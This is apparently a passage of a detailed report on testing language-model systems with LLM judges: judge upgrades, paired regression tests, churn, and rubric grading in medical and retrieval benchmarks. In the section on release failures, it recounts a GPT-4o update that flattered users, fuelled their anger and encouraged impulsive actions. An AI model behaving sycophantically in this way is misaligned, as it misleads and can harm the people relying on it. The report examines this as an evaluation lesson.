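A stricter judging prompt made the test harder because it lowered the scores and could set off the product alarm. The monitor still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in every run on summaries. These results required frequent checks and a wait of up to 300 items before the monitor identified the product as the cause. In a separate test with only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

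Frequent checking can also produce false alarms. When Li applied an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, it raised an alarm in 75 percent of the streams of assistant replies in which nothing had changed. Each check adds a small chance of a false alarm. A team that checks continuously needs a sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the team checks. Li used a limit of 10 percent.

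### A newer judge isn't just a stricter or kinder one

Teams often replace a judge because they expect a newer or larger model to be more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each judge with the next larger or newer one in its family on three labeled sets of pairwise comparisons.

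The step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was the only one that clearly improved accuracy, and it did so on only two of the three sets. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46 to 62 percent. On PandaLM, a set of broader comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest (77 against 78 percent). Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, with no significant differences. The latest release, M2.7, still changed 14.7 percent of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

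Two judges with the same accuracy can give different verdicts, because one may correct 50 of the other's mistakes and make 50 new ones. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how relevant passages were to search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7 percent of the passages that the older version had graded correctly.

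The effect of an upgrade also depended on the judging prompt. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with people on one collection fell from 56 to 36 percent under one prompt and rose from 39 to 45 percent under another. A judging prompt that worked well on one version therefore needs to be rechecked on the next.

In the worked example, it's tempting to add seven points to every score from the new judge. This would be reasonable only if the new judge were stricter by the same amount on every output. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, which call for different responses:

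| What changed in the judge | Evidence on the anchor set | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Its overall strictness | Scores shift but the order of outputs holds | Estimate the shift and adjust for it |
| How it ranks outputs | Outputs change places more than when the same judge scores them twice | Rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge |
| Its ability to tell outputs apart | Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

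They found all three when successive versions of open models scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could reconcile their scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that Mistral had become more lenient.

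Zhang and Yang recommend checking for these changes with about 200 judge calls on an anchor set before adopting a new judge. The set should include good, bad and typical outputs. This check can identify the kind of change but give a poor estimate of its size. As a judge, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the larger collection. If the old outputs for the full test still exist, rescoring all of them is safer than adjusting by an estimate from a few anchors.

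### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Once the judge and inputs are fixed, chance is the remaining alternative to a real drop in the score. Suppose a pinned judge marks two models' replies to the same 200 prompts:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Old model fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The pass rate has fallen from 80 to 73 percent. If the developer treats these as results from two separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the seven-point difference is 4.2 points. The p-value is about 0.10, so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

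But the models answered the same prompts, so, as in the earlier comparison of two support prompts, the difference comes entirely from the results that changed: 24 from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. Its standard error is:

√(24 + 10 − (24 − 10)²/200) / 200 = 0.029, or 2.9 points

McNemar's test uses only the 34 prompts whose result changed. If the models were equally good, each of these results would be as likely to change in one direction as the other. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would then happen about 2 percent of the time (an exact p-value of 0.024), so the paired test detects the drop.

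*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test when the only question is whether the new system is worse. In the example, this halves the p-value to 0.012. The paper also calculates that when each system is right about half the time and 10 percent of results change, an unpaired analysis makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

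They developed the method to check whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then repeated the run with changes that shouldn't affect its quality, such as different hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of results changed, but the losses and gains were about equal, and the method correctly detected no drop in accuracy.

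Storing some of the model's intermediate calculations in a less precise format changed 9.0 percent of results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a drop the test detected easily (p ≈ 0.00002). Another compressed version changed 8.7 percent of results without losing accuracy, so a large number of changed results is not in itself a regression.

The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues report detecting is 0.29 points, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 questions. This result is borderline. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and raised an alarm if any p-value was below 0.05, which could increase the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 percent. The lowest p-value was 0.025, which would not pass a strict correction for three tests.

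Most product tests are far too small to detect a drop of that size. The table shows how many prompts are needed, by their formula, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Real drop | 5% of results change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,370 |

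A net loss of a given size is harder to detect when more results change, some for the better and some for the worse. A model swap usually needs a larger test than a small prompt edit because it tends to change more results.

A test that finds no significant drop doesn't rule one out. With a standard error of 2.9 points, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true loss of more than five points. A team that can tolerate a two-point loss should check that the confidence interval excludes a larger one before releasing the model.

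McNemar's test works only for pass/fail results. For scores on a scale, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which compares the measured drop with the drops produced by randomly swapping the two systems' scores. Neither test can rule out that the judge's errors caused the drop.

### A small net change can hide many losses

In the example, the new model also improved on 10 prompts. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, April 2026) measured this churn, meaning changes in both directions that partly cancel in the average. It had two pairs of small open models answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, to separate lasting changes from lucky or unlucky answers.

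| Upgrade | Change in accuracy | Questions reliably improved | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The losses also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen3 got worse at law, so a legal product that adopted Qwen3 for its higher average might have given users worse answers.

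A single run does not reliably show which questions have changed. For the Llama models, it missed 42 percent of the questions on which Cacioli found a reliable change, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise. Some of the 24 prompts that went from pass to fail will therefore pass again without any change to the system, so a developer should rerun each one several times before trying to fix it.

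The evidence that these losses exceed chance is weaker for Qwen3. When Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels, there were often as many apparent losses as with the real labels. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives stronger evidence from newer commercial models. Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels, almost no questions met this standard.

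All three upgrades brought both gains and losses on each of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics but did worse on 6 percent of the questions. A higher average therefore doesn't guarantee that an upgrade is safe for every use. A team should separately check the tasks that must keep working, including those in the regression suite that Anthropic recommends for tasks the system already handles.

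Xu and Wu also show how much a regression can depend on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions when the scoring code required the exact format, but 0.04 points lower when the code ignored minor formatting differences. The stricter score matters if another program has to read the output, while the looser one may be more relevant for a customer reading a support reply.

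### What the test suite doesn't measure

Even a well-controlled comparison can't detect a loss in something the test suite doesn't measure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes such a case in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company had found its new model, Opus 4.7, too wordy, so it added a limit to the system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task required more detail.

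The prompt passed several weeks of internal testing with no regressions, and Anthropic released it on April 16. While investigating user complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

Anthropic does not state how it graded that evaluation, so the case is not evidence for or against LLM judges. It also doesn't give the number of tasks. The original suite may have lacked the kind of task the limit harmed, or been too small to detect the drop. If 10 percent of results change, a suite of 100 tasks has only about a 24 percent chance of detecting a three-point drop.

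Two other changes to Claude Code caused complaints in the same period, and neither was a model swap. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, but the company accepted this tradeoff until users objected. Later that month, a bug made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in those sessions.

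The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. A developer who sees a drop after a model swap should check whether the surrounding software changed too. If it did, running the old and new models with the same software shows how much of the drop comes from the model. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and tests the effect of individual lines.

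OpenAI had a similar failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later.

The automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to release the model based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

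Human feedback may have contributed to this failure. The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favor agreeable replies. A developer who had checked an LLM judge against those ratings could have found close agreement and still missed the problem, because a user may like a reply that encourages a bad decision. Human labels help only if the people giving them assess the quality that matters. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that concerns about a model's behavior could block a launch even when the measured results looked good.

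## Do fixed rubrics make the grading of long answers reliable?

A fixed rubric makes grading long answers more repeatable, and average rubric scores can rank systems in much the same order as people do. The score for a single answer is far less reliable. A rubric also can't correct for a judge that is too lenient or for criteria that miss the worst faults.

### Why long answers are hard to judge whole

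Suppose a research report makes 50 factual claims. Forty-five are right, three contain trivial mistakes and two contain mistakes that would lead the reader to a bad decision. A judge that gives the report one overall score has to find the five mistakes, decide how serious each one is and weigh them against everything the report does well. Two judges could both give it 7 out of 10 for different reasons, and the developer couldn't tell from the scores whether either had found the two serious mistakes. A longer report gives the judge more to check, and the judge can also mistake length for thoroughness.

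A rubric breaks the overall judgment into small yes/no questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes rules for writing such questions about answers based on medical records. Each question should make sense on its own and concern what the answer says, not how the system produced it. It should also name the exact fact to look for. If the question is only whether the answer mentions the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, an answer with the wrong value will pass. Where safety is at stake, at least one question should check that the answer doesn't recommend something dangerous. If a conclusion is debatable, the rubric should test the reasoning instead.

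### Scoring a medical answer

A patient writes, "I've taken ibuprofen every day for two weeks for my back. Today my stools are black and sticky. Will an antacid help?" Reply A explains a lot over several paragraphs but suggests trying an antacid for a few days. Reply B, in three sentences, tells the patient to stop the ibuprofen and see a doctor today because the stomach may be bleeding.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
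|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get medical care the same day | +10 | No | Yes |
| Explains that black, sticky stools can mean bleeding | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of an emergency, such as fainting | +4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions that iron tablets can also blacken stools | +3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests taking an antacid and waiting | −9 | Yes | No |

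A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the 30 positive points available. Reply A gets (7 + 6 + 4 + 3 − 9) / 30, or 37 percent, and reply B gets 23/30, or 77 percent.

This result depends on the weights and the negative criterion. A would win by 80 percent to 60 if the rubric left out the negative criterion and weighted the five positive ones equally. Some of the judge's mistakes also affect the score more than others. If the judge overlooks the advice to wait, A's score rises by 30 points, while a mistake about iron tablets changes it by ten.

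Negative criteria also distinguish a harmful statement from a missing one. An answer that gives no dose and an answer that gives the wrong dose both fail the criterion "states the correct dose", though the second is more dangerous. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) has the judge mark a failed criterion as either an omission or an error.

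Even with negative points, a long answer can offset a serious mistake by meeting many minor criteria. One remedy is to cap the score when an answer contains such a mistake. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) includes a truthfulness rubric in which a single false core claim limits the score to 0.9 out of 4. Another remedy is to require success on every essential part. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), PhysicianBench, a test of agents that work with patient records, counts a run as successful only if it passes both the code checks and the rubric.

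### Agreement with physicians on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applied this kind of scoring on a large scale. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to a comparison of the two benchmarks in *ClinConsensus* (2026). The criteria came from 262 physicians, and GPT-4.1 marked each one as met or not met.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using the F1 score, which combines two measures. For "met" verdicts, precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians also gave, and recall is the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge found:

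F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 or less. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. It reports a similar result for MedHELM, another medical benchmark, where a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another. The intraclass correlations were 0.47 and 0.43 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement.

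So the judges did about as well as a second physician, but physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. In the HealthBench check, physicians also labeled only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands that were each written for a single conversation.

Changing the judge can affect the two kinds of criteria differently. *MeditronFO* (2026) had Gemma 4 31B mark answers from gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1. With the model at a low level of reasoning in both cases, Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset. Gemma's score was also higher than the one GPT-4.1 had given the model at a high level of reasoning. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria for particular conversations and stricter on the 34 general ones, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the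 scores comparable.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, each with a rubric written by physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

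The models may have given better answers, or the rubrics may favor the exhaustive answers that models tend to write. A rubric made mostly of positive criteria favors length, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet one. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length to counter this, but the physicians' low score still doesn't show that a clinician would prefer the models' answers.

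### Whole systems and single questions

The best evidence on rubrics for answers based on search results comes from TREC, an annual series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it has retrieved, used 301 questions from Bing's search logs, each needing an explanation of up to 400 words. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could grade the answers using nuggets, which are short facts that a good answer should contain.

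GPT-4o read the relevant documents and built a list of up to 20 nuggets per question, labeling each one "vital" or "okay". It then marked each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. The main score was the share of vital nuggets that were fully supported. For one answer about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, GPT-4o marked two of four sampled vital nuggets as fully supported: that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It marked the exchange of slaves for firearms as partly supported, and the wars waged to capture more slaves as not supported. The answer scores 50 percent on those four nuggets.

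For comparison, NIST's assessors graded 45 systems on 56 of the questions. On 36 questions, they edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets and marked the answers themselves. The fully automatic ranking of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with theirs, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of systems in 18 differently. On the other 20 questions, the assessors also wrote the nuggets from scratch, and tau was 0.727. Part of the drop comes from using fewer questions, since tau fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited nuggets. Editing GPT-4o's drafts may also have influenced what the assessors counted as important, which would have raised agreement on the 36 questions.

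Agreement on individual questions was much lower. When the researchers ranked the 45 systems separately on each question with edited nuggets, the average tau was 0.490, which means the two rankings put about a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a judge marks ten equally weighted criteria per answer and gets each one right 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. These mistakes give one answer's score a standard error of 9.5 points out of 100, but give the average over 200 answers a standard error of only 0.7 points. If the judge treats every system alike, a developer could trust a comparison of averages even though the score of a particular answer could be badly wrong.

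The test also shows that marking answers is easier to automate than deciding which nuggets to look for. When GPT-4o marked answers against nuggets that people had edited, the average tau per question rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Some rise was to be expected because the people and the model were now using the same list, but it means that much of the earlier disagreement was about what a good answer should contain rather than whether an answer contained it. GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors, judging 27 percent of the edited nuggets fully supported compared with their 36 percent. This doesn't affect the ranking if it was equally strict with every system.

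The assessors took about an hour per question to edit the nuggets and about two and a half hours to write them from scratch. At the editing rate, a rubric for a fixed set of 50 test questions takes about 50 hours of expert work, and a judge can then apply it to every later version.

### Grading research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for much longer outputs. An AI agent had to reproduce the results of one of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code itself. Each rubric, written with one of the paper's authors, is a tree that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks only these smallest requirements, 8,316 in total, as pass or fail. Each larger requirement then gets the weighted average of the scores below it. If an experiment counts for half of the total and one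 of its requirements counts for a fifth of the experiment, failing that requirement lowers the total score by ten percentage points.

To test the judge, the researchers graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with those of several models.

| Judge | Macro-averaged F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
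| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current judges would do. The range is still informative because all the judges used the same detailed rubrics. GPT-4o mini did little better than guessing, despite the small, precise questions. Even o3-mini, which the researchers chose for their main results, was wrong on about one requirement in six.

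Even with the work divided up, most submissions were too long to fit in the judge's prompt, so the judge ranked the files by relevance and graded using only the top ten. If the evidence for a requirement was in a lower-ranked file, a clear criterion wouldn't help. The same problem can affect any long report with appendices or dozens of sources.

Evidence that LLM judges agree with people is harder to find for written research reports. *EvidenceAgentBench*, from November 2026, tests agents that search the medical literature and summarize the evidence. Its questions come from reviews published since July 2026, so most of the models are unlikely to have seen the conclusions in training. Its rubrics deduct points for some faults and check whether an answer conveys how certain the evidence is. But the rubrics are one author's drafts, and physicians haven't yet graded the answers. The sample and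 analysis for comparing physicians' grades with the judge's are already fixed, so the results can't influence how the author measures agreement. ARE-bench measured agreement between two LLM judges, not agreement with people.

### Criteria that change as people read the answers

Developers often discover what they care about only when they read outputs. For example, a developer writing a rubric for a support bot is unlikely to think of a rule against inventing courier pickups. If the developer adds that rule halfway through grading, the earlier answers will have been graded less strictly than the later ones.

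The usual solution is to revise the criteria while grading a first batch of outputs, then freeze them and rescore every version. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, did this for software that turns recordings of medical visits into chart notes. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases. For each case, a clinician read three to five notes from different versions of the software, chose the best and the worst, then wrote weighted criteria. An LLM judge scored those two notes three times with the new rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

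Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics led the judge to prefer the same output as the expert. A judge's preference may therefore differ from an expert's even when the judge applies criteria that seem clear to that expert. Any team can easily copy this check, since it needs only two outputs and one expert's opinion of them.

Passing the check doesn't show that a rubric will work on new outputs. The clinicians had already seen the two notes when they wrote the criteria, and the researchers discarded rubrics that failed to separate them. That selection partly explains the median gap of 83 points between the best and worst notes. Repeated scoring gave nearly identical results, but repeatable scores can still be biased. The consistency therefore doesn't prove that differences between versions reflect real quality, as Shah and colleagues argue it does. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which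 makes the software.

The choice of expert also mattered. Two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each case, and the judge used both to rank ten notes. In later rounds of the study, the average tau between the two rankings was only 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings put about three in ten pairs of notes in opposite order. Some of this disagreement arose because most notes had similarly high scores. A developer can still compare two versions fairly with one expert's rubric, but another expert's rubric might favor the other version.

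### Wording and strictness

Small changes in a rubric's wording can make a judge stricter or more lenient, and the effect may differ between criteria. In October 2025, Sprejer and colleagues simulated how such shifts affect a combined score. They had ten judges score 2,000 chatbot answers, with each judge using a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They then distorted the scores mathematically, rather than rewording the rubrics, to simulate a judge that was harsher, more generous or less likely to give extreme scores. Each distortion left the judge's own ranking of the answers unchanged.

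This distortion can still change the overall ranking. Suppose answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and answer B scores 6 and 7. A wins, with an average of 7 against 6.5. If a change in wording makes the accuracy judge give fewer high scores, A's accuracy score might fall to 7 while B's stays at 6. The accuracy judge still ranks A first, but B now wins overall, by 6.5 to 6.

The researchers measured how well the combined scores predicted a set of preferences, using R², the share of the variation in preferences that the scores explain. The distortions reduced the R² of a plain average by up to 40 percent. The R² fell much less for models that had learned to convert each judge's scores into preferences. But learning that conversion requires preference labels, and in this experiment the labels came from a language model playing 14 characters. The study therefore shows how a plain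 average can fail, but not how often rewording a real rubric causes that failure.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much current judges differ in strictness when they use the same rubric wording. The researchers trained two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges then scored the models' answers to 200 scenarios on seven qualities. For correctness, the judges had a reference answer and a description of each of the five possible scores.

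| Judge | Granite's correctness | Qwen's correctness | Share of scores at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.730 | 0.701 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.857 | 0.821 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.880 | 0.869 | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.927 | 0.942 | 84% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 0.950 | 0.956 | 82% |

Granite's score varied by 22 points out of 100 depending on the judge, while no judge scored the two models more than four points apart. A developer's report that the coach was "95 percent correct" would therefore mostly reflect the choice of judge. The comparison between the models was steadier but inconclusive. Three judges scored Granite higher and two scored Qwen higher, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. No dental expert graded the answers, so the study can't show how strict the judges should have been.

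The same study includes a test that needs no expert. Thirty-five of Qwen's answers ran until they hit the length limit, mostly because the model had started repeating itself or adding unrelated text. Four judges scored these answers much lower for relevance than other answers from the same versions of Qwen. Granite 4.2 30B barely lowered its score (0.98 against 0.99), and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the faulty answers slightly higher for completeness. A developer can run a similar test by adding a known fault to some stored answers and checking that the score falls on the criterion the fault should affect.

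A developer can test the rubric's wording by paraphrasing it and rescoring both systems' stored outputs. If the new wording lowers both scores by five points, the comparison still holds. If it changes which system wins, the rubric is too ambiguous to show which is better, and someone has to decide what the criterion should mean.

### Scores that reach a ceiling

A rubric stops showing improvement once most answers meet nearly all its criteria. Shah and colleagues scored seven versions of the charting software. The first four had median scores of 83 to 84 percent. The last three, which used newer models, had medians of 94 to 95 percent, and at least a quarter of the notes from each scored 100. One of these three versions was meant to reduce costs and another to shorten the prompts. Either change might have lowered quality in ways the criteria didn't cover, even though the medians were nearly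 identical.

The choice of test questions affects this too. In results that OpenAI published for its GPT-5 models, seven models scored between 89 and 97 percent on HealthBench's general criteria, but between 0 and 46 percent on the hard conversations. GPT-5 Thinking Mini came first on the general criteria, while the full GPT-5 Thinking came first on the hard conversations.

A ceiling is a bigger problem when a developer is choosing between prompts than when checking for regressions, because a score near 100 percent can still fall. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review software company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, so the company built a harder test.

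When many answers get perfect scores, a developer should find out whether the answers are good or the judge is lenient before adding harder questions. In the dental study, Gemma gave full marks for correctness to 84 percent of answers and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 percent, so harder scenarios might not have been the right fix. Reading 20 answers with perfect scores should show whether they deserved them. If they did, the developer can add harder cases or criteria, then rescore the old outputs so that the versions remain comparable.

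### What the criteria miss

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still give a misleading score if the criteria are wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. It set aside 150 that weren't clinical, such as those about formatting. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985, or 89 percent. They didn't cover 67, contradicted 28, and stated that consensus or evidence was lacking for the remaining nine.

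Gemini 3 Flash did most of the matching, with manual checks, so the counts are approximate. A physician may also have good reasons to depart from a guideline. But if about 3 percent of the clinical criteria contradict guidelines, a system could lose points for following the guidelines. Comparing the criteria with guidelines also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. A second expert could look for gaps by listing what a good answer needs before seeing the rubric.

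Sprejer and colleagues' results suggest a related danger in learning the weights from preferences. When they trained a model to predict preferences from the ten judges' scores, harmlessness was among the qualities that contributed least. Most of the answers may have been harmless, in which case the harmlessness score would have been little help in predicting preferences. A medical product that took its weights from such a model could give almost no weight to safety.

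False claims are the hardest gap in a rubric to fix, because a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every falsehood it might contain. TREC's nugget score measures only coverage, so an answer can get full marks while including several invented facts. A report that covers eight of ten required facts gets 80 percent for coverage even if six of its 40 claims are false.

A general criterion such as "contains no invented facts" doesn't make grading reliable if the judge has no way to check the facts. In the dental study, Granite 4.2 30B flagged invented claims in 4 percent of 400 answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged them in 30 percent. About a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags had no support from any other judge. Those flags may have been false alarms or errors that the other judges missed, and only an expert or a reliable source could settle which.

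For research agents, Anthropic recommends separate checks that retrieved sources support the report's claims, that the report covers the key facts and that its sources are authoritative. A report can pass the first check and still rely on bad sources or omit the main finding. The judge needs the text of the sources for the first check. Checking every claim in a long report takes a lot of work, so a team could check a random sample of claims from each version and always include those a reader is most likely to act on.

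### Which controls have measured support

Zheng and colleagues' test with GPT-4 directly supports giving judges reference answers when they grade mathematics. But in the dental study, judges given the same reference answer still differed widely in strictness. A language model wrote that study's reference answers and no expert had checked them, so some may have been wrong. Anthropic recommends confirming that the reference answer passes the test's checks, which can expose a broken criterion before it affects any system's score.

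*RubricsTree* (2026) compared a structured set of health criteria, written with experts, with the general principles that one company used for evaluation. Agreement with six experts who hadn't helped prepare the criteria rose from a kappa of 0.43 with the general principles to 0.79 with the structured criteria, and from 0.30 to 0.66 on explanations. This strongly supports using specific criteria, but it doesn't show that an expert has to write each one.

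Shah and colleagues tested that more directly by having OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for every case. In the first four rounds, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. In later rounds, they agreed with o3's at least as much as with each other (a tau of 0.42 to 0.46), and o3's cost roughly a thousandth as much. This was partly because the ceiling reduced agreement between clinicians. Reusing general criteria also saves money. Two experts checked the reusable criteria in *Health-SCORE* (2026) over several weeks, whereas 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. A sensible compromise is to let a model draft the criteria and have an expert edit them, as NIST's assessors did.

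The evidence for using a separate judge call for each quality is weaker. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, the average of ten single-quality judges explained 50 percent of the variation in simulated preferences, compared with 35 percent for the best of the ten alone. This supports measuring several qualities, but they didn't test one judge that scored all ten in a single call. The Guardian summary study, which compared summaries one criterion at a time, found a gain in consistency but couldn't test accuracy.

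Anthropic gives no measurement of how well an "unknown" option discourages guessing. The developer must also decide how to score unknowns. If a judge answers yes to six criteria, no to two and unknown to two, the answer scores 60 percent when unknowns count as failures and 75 percent when they are excluded. If a new prompt makes replies vaguer, a judge may answer "unknown" more often, and excluding those verdicts could make a loss of quality look like a gain. The developer should therefore choose the rule before scoring and report the share of unknowns for each version.
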